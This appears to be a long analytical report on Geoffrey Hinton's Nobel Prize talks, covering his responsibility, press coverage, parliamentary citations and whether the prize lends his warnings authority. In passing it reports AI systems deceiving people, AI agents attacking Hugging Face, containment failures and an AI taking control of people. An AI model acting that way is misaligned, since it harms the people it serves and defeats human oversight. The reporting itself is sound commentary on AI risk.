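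The idea that machines might take control was already known, however. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect it to happen at some stage. Hinton mentioned Turing's remark in the Nobel interview, and said that most people do not think about the problem until it gets close. He and his colleagues had therefore known of the idea but considered it too remote to work on.

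Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. That excuse is weaker than it may seem, because research can take that long too. The Boltzmann machine took 29 years to lead to better speech recognition on Android phones. If finding out how to control a superintelligence is as hard as Hinton believes, expecting one in 30 years was a reason to start working on it, and he was right to wish that he had.

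His circumstances had also changed well before he began to warn the public. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 *New Yorker* article, Raffi Khatchadourian describes a conversation between Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had just written a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The phrase echoes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later said that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet".

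Hinton was working at Google by then, and he stayed for another eight years even though he expected governments to misuse AI. He still thought superintelligence was decades away, so his staying does not show that he knowingly took the risk he now fears most. His statement that he "wasn't very aware of the risks" is fair for 1985 but much less so for 2015.

### Would somebody else have done it?

By 2025 Hinton had put a figure on his "normal excuse" of 2023. He told Zhao that science would have had to wait a long time without Newton or Einstein, but that without him "things might have been delayed a week or two". He thinks that when the media credit one person with a scientific discovery, it is nearly always nonsense. He is at least consistent, since he plays down his share of the credit as well as the blame.

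The field's history supports part of his claim. Other researchers had published the restricted Boltzmann machine and versions of backpropagation before he did, and deep networks soon worked without his pre-training.

A week or two is still hard to believe. A delay of a year or more seems more likely, though nobody can measure it. In the same interview Hinton said that perhaps a hundred people in the world used to work on such ideas, so each had a reasonable chance of finding a good one. In a field that small, a very productive person is harder to replace. By his own account, Sejnowski would not have found the theory of Boltzmann machines without Hinton. Hinton also kept a research group going while the subject was unpopular and taught people who went on to build the industry, among them Sutskever and, as CJME reports, two founders of the AI company Cohere.

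The length of the delay matters because Hinton's complaint is about time. If the danger is that superintelligence will arrive before anybody knows how to live with it, an extra two or three years could be valuable, provided people used them to work on safety. Few people were working on safety before 2012, and a general delay might have slowed their work too.

### What is a scientist responsible for?

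Even if somebody else would have done the research, that wouldn't make it right for Hinton to do it, just as a burglar isn't excused because another burglar was about to break in. The excuse can reduce the harm attributed to Hinton, but only his beliefs at the time can show whether he acted well, and his beliefs in the 1980s show that he did.

Sharing the work with many others does not remove responsibility either. The philosopher Jonathan Glover made this point in 1975 with a story about a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunch. Each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl, so none makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but together they leave everyone hungry. If "I was only one of many" were a good defence, nobody would be responsible for the missing lunches. The bandits know they are stealing, however, whereas Hinton and his colleagues thought they were doing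 something useful.

The philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists, like everybody else, must avoid recklessness and negligence. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and negligence means overlooking a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Hinton distinguishes two kinds of regret and counts regret as guilty only if the person knew at the time that the act was wrong, which leaves out negligence. But people also blame one another for not thinking. In wishing he had thought about safety sooner, Hinton may therefore be admitting a small fault, one he shared with nearly everybody in his field.

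Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal and used to work at Google, criticized Hinton for a more recent silence. In 2023 she told *Fast Company* that he had not spoken up when Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell took risks to oppose Google. The two had led the company's research on AI ethics, and both had lost their jobs by early 2021, after a dispute that began with a paper on the dangers of large language models. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less serious for humanity's existence than an AI takeover. Even if he is right, he was one of Google's most famous researchers, and supporting the two women would have harmed him less than criticizing the company harmed them.

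A person can also be responsible without being at fault, and this may best describe Hinton's sadness. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought the driver would feel something more than an onlooker's sorrow and would want to make amends. He called this feeling agent-regret. Hinton told Newsnight that he was sad to have put his life into this technology, which an onlooker could not say. He told Zhao that he now sees warning people about the risks as his mission.

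He has said less about what other scientists owe society. When the Nobel interviewer asked him, he replied that scientists understand AI much better than politicians or the public do, then complained about colleagues who deny that chatbots understand what they say. He was clearer at his press conference on 8 October, where, according to the University of Toronto, he defended research driven by curiosity but also asked scientists to think about how to direct technology towards good uses. For most discoveries, people can follow their curiosity first and deal with the uses later, but Hinton fears that superintelligence will not leave enough time for that.

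## How did the press report the two talks?

News reports of Hinton's lecture are hard to find. Journalists wrote far more about the announcement of the prize in October, the press conference of 7 December and the award ceremony. Those who covered the banquet speech emphasized different parts of it. One editor led with superintelligence and another with corporate profits, while the most widely available Canadian report was mainly about pride. The speech was in the news again seven months later, this time presented as the confession of a man who regretted everything.

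### Prize and danger in one headline

The press linked the award to the dangers of AI from the first day, and the Nobel organisation supplied some of the material. On 8 October 2024 it released a recording of its telephone interview with Hinton. *British ‘godfather of AI’ awarded Nobel prize*, in the London business newspaper City AM, took most of its quotations from that recording, and the rest of its headline reads "warns tech could 'get out of control'". The Jersey Evening Post began its report with his warning of AI's "growing danger". The Irvine Times, a local paper in Scotland, ran the same text, so a single agency report probably spread this angle to many papers at once.

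American magazines went further and focused on the contradiction between Hinton's prize and his fears about the work that won it. Popular Science ran the headline *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity*. Fortune called him "a walking paradox" and compared him to Prometheus, Cassandra and Oppenheimer. In the trade press, Mobile World Live reported that he had used the prize to repeat his fears of AI running "amok".

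The press's focus on Hinton's fears about AI came from Hinton himself. He told the Nobel interviewer that he worried about "systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control". City AM and Popular Science both printed those words, as did AFP's *Geoffrey Hinton, soft-spoken godfather of AI* (2024). He gave the BBC almost the same sentence, according to the University of Toronto's press round-up, *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*. He was switching between the BBC and the *New York Times* in the middle of interviews that day, and evidently had an answer prepared. The focus also predated the prize, since his departure from Google in 2023 had already produced many headlines about the "godfather of AI" and his fears.

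In the Nobel interview, Hinton had put the benefits of AI first, but the headlines did not reflect that order. According to the same University of Toronto round-up, he also stressed to the *Globe and Mail* that AI would do "tremendous good". *Popular Science* reported that he sounded "markedly less pessimistic" than before, but only well into the article.

The Nobel Prize Museum also raises the possible dangers of AI in its slides for Swedish schools, *Fysikpriset 2024* (2024). It explains the visible and hidden neurons of a Boltzmann machine, then asks pupils whether AI might threaten human values as well as give people valuable tools.

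### The lecture and the press conference

In December, news outlets covered the press conference much more than the lecture. AFP's story was about two laureates who wanted strong regulation of AI. The news agency BSS carried that report in Bangladesh, and the NZ Herald published what appears to be the same text. The Canadian Press, Canada's national news agency, wrote its own story about Hinton's wish that he had thought of safety sooner, and Asia Business Daily covered the event for South Korean readers.

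The news agencies seem to have covered the lecture mainly through photographs. Pontus Lundahl of the Swedish agency TT photographed Hinton and Hopfield at Stockholm University, and both AFP and the Associated Press distributed his pictures. In Alberta, the Medicine Hat News used one of them to illustrate *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton receives Nobel Prize in physics* (Deschamps, 2024), a report on the award ceremony that mentions the lecture only in the caption.

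Kalvapalle wrote the fullest account, for Hinton's own university. He traced the path from Hopfield's network to the restricted Boltzmann machine but did not explain how the network learns, the main subject of the lecture. He then covered a panel of experts that the university had convened in Stockholm and a separate question session in which Hinton talked about risk. BetaKit gave the lecture one paragraph and quoted only Hinton's joke about expecting the prize for medicine.

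The press had good reasons to neglect the lecture. Hinton was explaining an idea about 40 years old, on a Sunday morning, and the organisers did not give reporters a text right away. At the press conference, reporters could ask what they liked and got short answers on topics their readers already knew about. The lecture also avoided Hinton's most famous opinion, and an explanation of thermal equilibrium is hard for a news editor to turn into a headline.

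### Pride, profits and superintelligence

The Canadian Press published at least three versions of its report on 10 December, and they give quite different impressions of the day. The shortest, by Deschamps, covers the ceremony, the university's viewing parties and a donation to charity, but doesn't mention any risk. A longer version, CTV News' *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton receives Nobel Prize in physics*, adds a list of dangers Hinton has raised over the years, but nothing from the banquet. The longest, on the website of radio station CJME, opens with Hinton "beaming" on the stage and says there was "only pride" in Stockholm and Toronto. It runs to more than 30 paragraphs, of which two, near the end, quote the banquet speech.

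The timing explains much of this. The ceremony began at 10:00 Toronto time, but the banquet speeches were not due until 16:35. The two shorter versions could easily have gone out before Hinton spoke, and the agency then seems to have added his speech to a story it had already written about a celebration. A story that started from the speech would probably have been much darker.

*Smarter-than-human digital beings 'no longer science fiction,' Hinton says in Nobel speech* (Hemmadi, 2024) summed up the banquet speech in two paragraphs the next day for The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The headline comes from the last lines of the speech, but the article is mostly about useful assistants, surveillance, weapons and companies that won't put safety first. It never mentions that people might lose control. A reader who saw only the headline would have learned that Hinton expects superhuman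 machines, but not why they worry him.

BetaKit, a site that covers technology start-ups, chose the complaint about companies for its headline. It was the only one of these outlets to print the whole speech, apart from the formal greeting. The complaint takes up one sentence out of 13, but it is the most newsworthy one, because many people had already warned of superintelligence, while few had used a royal banquet to accuse companies of neglecting safety.

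The University of Toronto said less about the speech. Its article *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton receives Nobel medal, diploma at Stockholm ceremony* covers the banquet, where Hinton told Swedish Television that the day had been "very exciting but also very exhausting", but does not mention that he gave a speech there. Six days later, in the university's picture story, Matti (2024) quoted his hope that people will share the benefits of AI, and covered all the warnings in half a sentence with a link to the full text.

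Shortly before the trip, University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton* discussed his fear of superintelligence at length, along with his calls for regulation and more spending on safety, so the university was not hiding his views. Its articles from Stockholm were meant to celebrate a professor and, through him, the university. The Swedish Television interview had a similar emphasis, at least on the Nobel website, where its title is Hinton's recollection that everybody else had called neural networks "a ridiculous thing to study".

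| Outlet | Date | Event | Headline | Quoted or reported | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City AM (British) | 8 October 2024 | Announcement | British 'godfather of AI' awarded Nobel prize but warns tech could 'get out of control' | Productivity, loss of control, need for research | Particular kinds of misuse |
| Popular Science (American) | October 2024 | Announcement | 'Godfather of AI' wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity | Productivity, loss of control | Particular kinds of misuse |
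| AFP (agency) | 10 October 2024 | Announcement | Geoffrey Hinton, soft-spoken godfather of AI | "I would do the same again"; loss of control | Benefits |
| Fortune (American) | 10 October 2024 | Announcement | Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man of alarm | Mostly interviews from 2023 | His remarks on winning |
| Kalvapalle (university) | 10 December 2024 | Lecture | U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate | Interpreting images; worries from a separate session | How the network learns |
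| Deschamps (Canadian agency) | 10 December 2024 | Ceremony | 'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton receives Nobel Prize in physics | The award, the donation | All risks |
| CTV News (same agency) | 10 December 2024 | Ceremony | As above | Committee chair, former student, press conference | Both talks |
| CJME (same agency) | 10 December 2024 | Ceremony, banquet | Opens with Hinton "beaming" | End of the speech | The lecture; misuse as described in the speech |
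| University of Toronto | December 2024 | Ceremony, banquet | U of T's Geoffrey Hinton receives Nobel medal, diploma at Stockholm ceremony | Interview with Swedish Television | The speech |
| Hemmadi (Canadian) | 11 December 2024 | Banquet | Smarter-than-human digital beings 'no longer science fiction,' Hinton says in Nobel speech | Assistants, surveillance, weapons, companies | Loss of control, the lecture |
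| BetaKit (Canadian) | December 2024 | Ceremony, lecture, banquet | Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits" in Nobel Prize acceptance speech | The whole speech | Most of the lecture's content |
| Matti (university) | 16 December 2024 | The whole week | In photos | Sharing the benefits | What the warnings were |
| Nobel Prize Monthly | August 2025 | Banquet | A warning on the dangers of AI (section heading) | Short-term risks, need for research | Benefits, companies |

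### Errors

Most of the mistakes in these reports are harmless. Kalvapalle wrote that the lecture was at the Swedish Academy, which awards the literature prize. He may have confused it with the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the physics prize and had hosted the press conference the day before. BetaKit wrote that Hinton's lecture was "for his fellow laureates", although anyone could register. Deschamps called Hopfield a computer scientist, City AM once called Hinton "Hilton", and the University of Toronto dated Alfred Nobel's will to 1885, ten years too early.

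BetaKit's quotation from the lecture contains a more serious error. The quoted sentence is about a learning procedure that Hinton found with Sejnowski, who did not share the prize. An editor replaced some of Hinton's words with Sejnowski's name in brackets, so the sentence credits Sejnowski alone.

The phrase "acceptance speech" caused more confusion. AFP used it in October for Hinton's remarks after the telephone call from Stockholm, two months before he accepted the prize. BetaKit, Matti and the Longterm Wiki used it for the banquet speech. A reader who sees "regret" quoted from an acceptance speech in one article and "short-term profits" in another will naturally assume both come from the same talk. The Longterm Wiki's summary also describes Hinton as worried about goals "misaligned with human values", a common phrase in AI safety that he did not use at the banquet.

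The NZ Herald may have misread Hinton's wish that he had thought about safety earlier, which it took as an allusion to an AI arms race. He did complain about weapons at that press conference, but he had tied the same wish to the existential threat the day before, and The Canadian Press also connected the remark to superintelligence.

### The speech returns in July 2025

On 26 July 2025, the British entertainment site LADbible published *‘Godfather of AI’ shared chilling warning to world after winning Nobel prize* (Jones, 2025). Jones wrote of Hinton that "it appears that he regrets it all" and that he had voiced his warnings "during his Nobel speech". She gave the year of the prize, but in her opening sentence she wrote that he "has spoken out", as if he had just done so.

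Nothing in the speech supports the remark about regret, and Hinton had denied feeling guilty regret in Stockholm three days before he gave it. The claim grew stronger over time. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported that a part of him regretted his life's work. After the award, The Wire, an Indian news site, wrote that he had "expressed regret about his role", citing his remark that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Popular Science wrote that he reportedly regretted "much of his life's work". By July 2025, the claim was that he regretted "all" of it, without the qualification "a part of him".

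Apart from that, Jones gave readers more of the speech than most journalists had in December. BetaKit's complete text is not in this comparison.

| Part of the speech | Hemmadi | CJME | Matti | Jones | Nobel Prize Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Echo chambers | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Surveillance | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Phishing | No | No | No | Yes | No |
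| New viruses | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Weapons | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Call to governments | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Companies and profit | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Call for research | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

CJME mentions autonomous weapons, but in a list of things Hinton has said elsewhere, alongside bias and fake news, which were not in the speech. Jones included every danger but neither remedy, so her readers got a "chilling" warning without learning that Hinton wanted governments to act and scientists to do research. She also left out the companies, the only ones he blamed.

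It is not clear what revived the speech. Jones did not say what prompted her article. Four days earlier, *Meet Geoffrey Hinton* (Ellis, 2025), on the website BreezyScroll, had covered the same dangers in the same order as the speech, from echo chambers to beings more intelligent than people. Ellis repeated the speech's reference to short-term profits and its words "science fiction", and wrote of Hinton's "profound regret". She did not mention the banquet, and she added points from other interviews, such as his comparison of AI to a tiger cub. Two such articles in one week suggest a common source, most likely a video clip on social media.

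A clip of the speech was certainly on Instagram two months before the articles appeared. Coconote's *Insights from Geoffrey Hinton on AI* (2025), a machine-written note dated 26 May, describes the clip and comments on it that called the speech courageous and Hinton graceful. The account that posted it also advertised a podcast with Hinton and posts about other laureates, so it may have belonged to the Nobel organisation. The note is a poor source, since it attributes to Hinton a remark about AI lacking moral judgement that isn't in the speech, but it is enough to date the clip. Jones wrote that Hinton had warned "viewers" and quoted the formal greeting that BetaKit's transcript omits, so she probably worked from the official video or text.

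Hinton was also in the news for other reasons. On the day Jones's article appeared, he spoke at a large AI conference in Shanghai, and three days later the Indian business site Storyboard18 published *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks* (2025). The Shanghai speech cannot have prompted Ellis's article, which came out earlier, and Jones did not mention it. The most likely explanation is that an old clip was circulating, Hinton stories were popular, and a website needed an article. The recommendation in the Nobel Prize newsletter came in August, too late to have started the revival.

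### Is this how the press usually covers AI risk?

Coverage of Hinton, an expert famous for talking about the dangers of AI, was in some respects typical of AI reporting after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund examined 5,846 English-language news articles from the months before and after the launch. They found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after it, that the discussion centred more on experts and political leaders, and that journalists associated AI more closely with danger.

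The coverage fits older research less well. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the University of Oxford studied 760 articles from British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, and a third of the sources were from industry, almost twice the share of academics. Hinton had no product to announce, and by December 2024 he was criticising the industry. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues found that American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 mentioned AI's benefits more often than its risks, but were more specific about the risks. In October 2024 it was almost the reverse. City AM reported that AI would make healthcare more efficient, but described the risk only vaguely, as AI that might "get out of control".

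Some people who work on present harms, such as surveillance and discrimination, worry that headlines about superintelligence, like Hemmadi's in The Logic, distract the public from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. Hemmadi's headline therefore probably did little to distract readers from present harms, though the experiments measured reactions to a few short texts, not the effect of years of such headlines.

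The comparison with Hinton's case can only be rough. About 20 articles, most of them in English and free to read online, cannot show what proportion of the press mentioned the danger, especially as a search for Hinton's warnings mainly turns up articles about warnings. The sample also omits much of the coverage that people saw. The *Toronto Star* and the *Globe and Mail* put the award on their front pages in October, and CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, ran a television report that stressed curiosity-driven research and Hinton's role as a teacher. It is also unclear how many people read each article, and LADbible may well have reached more people with one careless sentence than BetaKit did with the entire speech.

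The biggest gap in this section is Swedish coverage. Swedish newspapers had reporters nearby and readers with a special interest in the Nobel week, so if any daily paper gave the lecture proper attention, it was probably a Swedish one. Swedish viewers could also watch the banquet speech live on television, so they depended least on the quotes journalists chose.

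## Did the prize give Hinton's warnings more weight?

The prize probably helped Hinton get people to listen, but there is little evidence that it changed what they thought. Nobody can measure what the banquet speech added. Members of Britain's House of Lords were already quoting his warnings in 2023. Since he won, politicians in three countries have called him a Nobel laureate, but the warnings they repeat come from his interviews and statements he signed.

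Hinton expected the prize to help. In October 2024 he hoped it would make him more credible in the dispute about whether language models understand what they say. Shortly before he left for Stockholm, he told the University of Toronto that his fame would also be "useful when I talk about AI risks," because the award would "make people take me more seriously." By then strangers were asking him for selfies. He had also been invited, probably because of the prize, to a webinar with winners of the Nobel Peace Prize on whether AI should help decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

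### Statements, a briefing and a letter

In 2025 Hinton signed two international statements that called for limits on AI. Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, but governments have not done so. A month later the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The list of signatories mentioned Hinton's Nobel Prize next to his name. Other laureates signed both statements, so the organisers could advertise a group of prizewinners as well as Hinton.

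In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has made particular use of Hinton's warnings. The two held a public discussion at Georgetown University on 18 November 2025, which Sanders's office advertised as a conversation with "Dr. Hinton". According to the Congressional Record (2026), Sanders told the Senate on 25 February 2026 that experts including "the godfather of AI" had warned him of "a real chance" that people could lose control, and in a speech on 22 June he attributed the same worry to "Nobel Prize winners like Dr. Geoffrey Hinton". He seems to use the two titles interchangeably.

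Sanders then invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, writes that the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face that July prompted the briefing. Hinton was due to speak alongside Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack. They had an hour, and nobody from the large AI companies was on the programme. Sanders called the speakers "some of the leading experts in the world", while the news site Common Dreams introduced Hinton as a "Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist".

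Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures, Ma reports. He also told the *Atlantic* that the argument that resonated with the senators was a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which checks that medicines are safe before companies may sell them, though this is his own impression of a closed meeting. Sanders had already announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so the briefing cannot have inspired it. Hinton may well have influenced the bill in their earlier conversations. Congress has not passed it.

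On 13 October, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that they want an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack and to record containment failures. This proposal is narrower than anything Hinton asked for at the banquet and is clearly a response to the events of the summer. The *Guardian* published an interview with him the same day, and Constantin's article about the letter and the interview introduces him as a "Nobel laureate".

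### What parliaments quote

Direct uses of the banquet speech are hard to find. None of the politicians in this table quoted it, and one of the debates took place before Hinton had the prize.

| Date | Occasion | How the speaker described Hinton |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2023 | House of Lords, Viscount Chandos | "Professor Geoffrey Hinton" |
| 8 January 2026 | House of Lords, Lord Goldsmith | "the godfather of AI", after a mention of people with Nobel Prizes |
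| 29 January 2026 | House of Lords, Lord Strasburger | "the godfather of AI" |
| 29 January 2026 | House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko | "the Nobel Prize winner" |
| 25 February 2026 | US Senate, Bernie Sanders | "the godfather of AI" |
| 26 February 2026 | Canadian Senate committee, the chair | "2024 Nobel laureate in physics" and "Godfather of AI" |
| 22 June 2026 | US Senate, Bernie Sanders | One of the "Nobel Prize winners" who are worried |

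In *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), from Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, Chandos remarked that other lords had already cited Hinton that day. He then quoted Hinton's view that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

Goldsmith's speech, in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), shows how the prize can add weight to an old warning. He said that people with Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards were warning of extinction, and cited a one-sentence statement that he said Hinton had "recently" signed. Hinton signed it in May 2023, more than a year before he won the prize. Strasburger quoted Hinton's remark that "It's a good time to be 76", which must also predate the banquet, since Hinton had turned 77 four days before it.

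The debate of 29 January on an international moratorium on superintelligence (Hansard, 2026) suggests that credibility was not the main obstacle. Tarassenko cited Hinton as a Nobel Prize winner, also cited Yann LeCun's opposite view, and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham called a risk of about 10% "pretty significant" but feared that a one-sided ban would let North Korea develop superintelligence first. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not cooperate. The minister did not promise a moratorium and would not speculate about new laws. These speakers took the danger seriously but disagreed about what could be done, and a physics prize does not help to settle that disagreement.

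The Canadian senators invited Hinton himself to give evidence. In the transcript published by the Senate of Canada (2026), the chair mentioned the prize before the nickname "Godfather of AI". Hinton advised Canada to work with other medium-sized countries to regulate American technology companies, according to The Wire Report's *‘Godfather of AI’ says Canada must align with medium-sized countries* (2026).

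### From control to care

The biggest change in Hinton's position since December 2024 is his proposal that developers build something like a maternal instinct into AI, so that it would care about people even when it was much cleverer than they were. He made the proposal in August 2025 at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, basing it on his example of the baby that controls its mother.

This differs from his request at the banquet for research on how to stop AI from wanting control. A mother may respond to her baby's cries, but she also decides nearly everything about its life. Hinton seems to accept this. He told the *Atlantic* that an AI so much smarter than people would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done", and that a very benevolent one would push people aside only when it was essential. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the photograph collection used to train AlexNet,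 disagreed with him at the same conference. She called for AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves. Her objection is strong, because an AI could care for people very well and still leave them few decisions to make.

Hinton's proposal is so far only a research goal, because nobody knows how to build a protective instinct into AI. In June 2026 he complained that the companies were pursuing intelligence when they should be making "lots and lots of bets" on how to develop "better beings" (Fortune, 2026). At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife that October, he asked whether a protective disposition could last in a system able to rewrite its own code. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* also quotes him on the alternative: "if we don't do that, we're toast."

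His call for independent testing is more practical but less new. In October 2023 Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts published a paper urging governments and companies to act, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students*. The paper already proposed that regulators examine advanced systems for dangerous abilities before companies deploy them. At the banquet Hinton made only a general call for governments to act. He has since been more specific again, and blunter about opposition to regulation. In a public debate with his former colleague Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, he compared the big AI companies to oil companies and said they did not want "regulations with teeth", according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says AI companies resistant to “regulations with teeth”*.

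He has also become more worried about how fast AI is developing. On BBC radio 17 days after the banquet, he said it was developing "much faster" than he had expected. The Morning Star's *We must be ‘very careful’ about speed of AI development* reported the remark under a headline that called him simply a "Nobel Prize winner". A year later, CNN asked whether he was more or less worried than when he left Google, and he answered, "I'm probably more worried." His reasons, reported in Ma (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026*, were that AI had improved faster than he had thought, particularly at reasoning and at deceiving people. In October 2026 he told the *Guardian* that people had "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating.

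Hinton's predicted dates have changed less than his tone. In Tenerife he called it plausible that AI would outperform people at almost all intellectual tasks within a decade, that is, by 2036. That falls in the middle of the range he gave in Stockholm, late 2028 to late 2043. The "couple of years" and the "one year" for Congress are deadlines for preparing, not predictions of when superintelligence will arrive.

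### Does a physics prize make anyone a forecaster?

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best statement of the objection at the 1974 Nobel banquet, where he said he would have advised against creating a prize in his own subject. He said the prize "confers on an individual an authority which in economics no man ought to possess", and suggested that laureates swear never to go beyond their competence in public. He did not think this mattered in the natural sciences, where a laureate mainly influences other experts, who soon correct him, but he worried about economists because they influence politicians, journalists and the public. Hinton's prize was in physics, but he now addresses those same groups, so Hayek's worry applies to him.

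How much weight the prize adds depends on the claim. When Hinton says that nobody programs what a neural network finally does, he is talking about his own subject, and the prize is evidence that he knows it. Forecasting when superintelligence will arrive takes other skills as well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed the predictions of 284 political experts for about two decades and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the famous ones tended to do worse than the obscure ones. AI researchers may be better at forecasting their own field, but fame doesn't guarantee accuracy. Hinton has no special training in policy, and he has asked governments to consult independent evaluators rather than take his word.

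Hinton's most embarrassing forecast is from 2016. He said at a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In May 2025 the *New York Times* found that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

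That is a fair reply about the technology, but he had also given career advice. Radiologists also consult other doctors, talk to patients and take legal responsibility. If students had followed his advice, hospitals would have had fewer radiologists when they needed more. He expected AI to replace the profession too soon, but he also underestimated AI progress in general, since he used to think superintelligence was decades away. His record therefore does not show that he always exaggerates.

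Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, went much further in September 2026. Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", Huang answered, according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). He called such predictions "hurtful" because they could frighten young people out of going to college, and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

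"All" is false, since Hinton bet on neural networks when most of his field thought them a waste of time. Huang also sells the chips on which companies train AI, so he has a large financial interest in optimism. But he is right that the percentage does not come from research. Hinton himself had told CNN the month before that estimates like his were a "wild guess" because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a percentage.

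Hinton replied in the *Guardian* that he had not predicted anything specific, only pointed to a serious risk. If you heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". He added that people had once dismissed AI agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction, but that "it's all happened".

The bus comparison shows why even a modest chance of disaster matters, but not that the chance is 10%, and a bus company could at least count past crashes. We think Hinton's position is reasonable if the figure only means that the risk is too large to ignore. But other people treat it as a measurement. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports that all four panellists at a discussion Sanders held in Washington agreed that warnings such as the "Nobel laureate" Hinton's 10% to 20% were not overstated. The figure is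 a wild guess, so it cannot really be overstated or understated, and the prize makes it easier to forget that it is a guess.

Hinton and Huang disagree less about what companies should do. Constantin notes that Huang told Klein in the same interview that AI labs should not release systems they don't control.

### What experiments show about endorsements

Researchers have often tested whether the same message persuades more people when it comes from a respected source. In the classic study, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. For example, they attributed an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible to either Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), the closest test of the Nobel Prize itself, Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked researchers to review a finance paper written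 by the laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known younger colleague.

Other experiments are about groups of experts. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments that told people what most scientists think about a disputed subject, usually climate change. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022) told Czech adults that about 90% of doctors trusted the Covid vaccines, although most people guessed that only half did. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) showed Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president, to test what happens when a scientific journal takes sides in politics.

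| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovland and Weiss | Yale students | Trusted or distrusted source | Net 23% moved towards the article's view, against 7%; no difference after four weeks |
| Huber and colleagues | More than 500 reviewers | Laureate's name, no name or unknown author's name | 23%, 48% and 65% recommended rejection |
| Van Stekelenburg and colleagues | 43 experiments | Told of the scientific consensus or not | Beliefs about the facts moved by 0.12 standard deviations |
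| Bartoš and colleagues | 2,101 Czech adults | Told of doctors' views or not | Vaccination about 4 percentage points higher |
| Zhang | 4,260 Americans | Shown the endorsement or not | Trump supporters asked for *Nature*'s Covid articles 38% less often |

The laureate's name had a very large effect on reviewers, although they are supposed to judge a paper on its merits. But they were deciding whether work in Smith's own field was good enough to publish, while Hinton is asking the public to accept a forecast and governments to restrict an industry. The experiments on consensus are closer to Hinton's case, and in them beliefs changed only a little, even though people learned that nearly all the experts agreed. AI experts disagree in public, and LeCun has the same Turing Award as Hinton, so a single laureate's warning would probably move opinion less.

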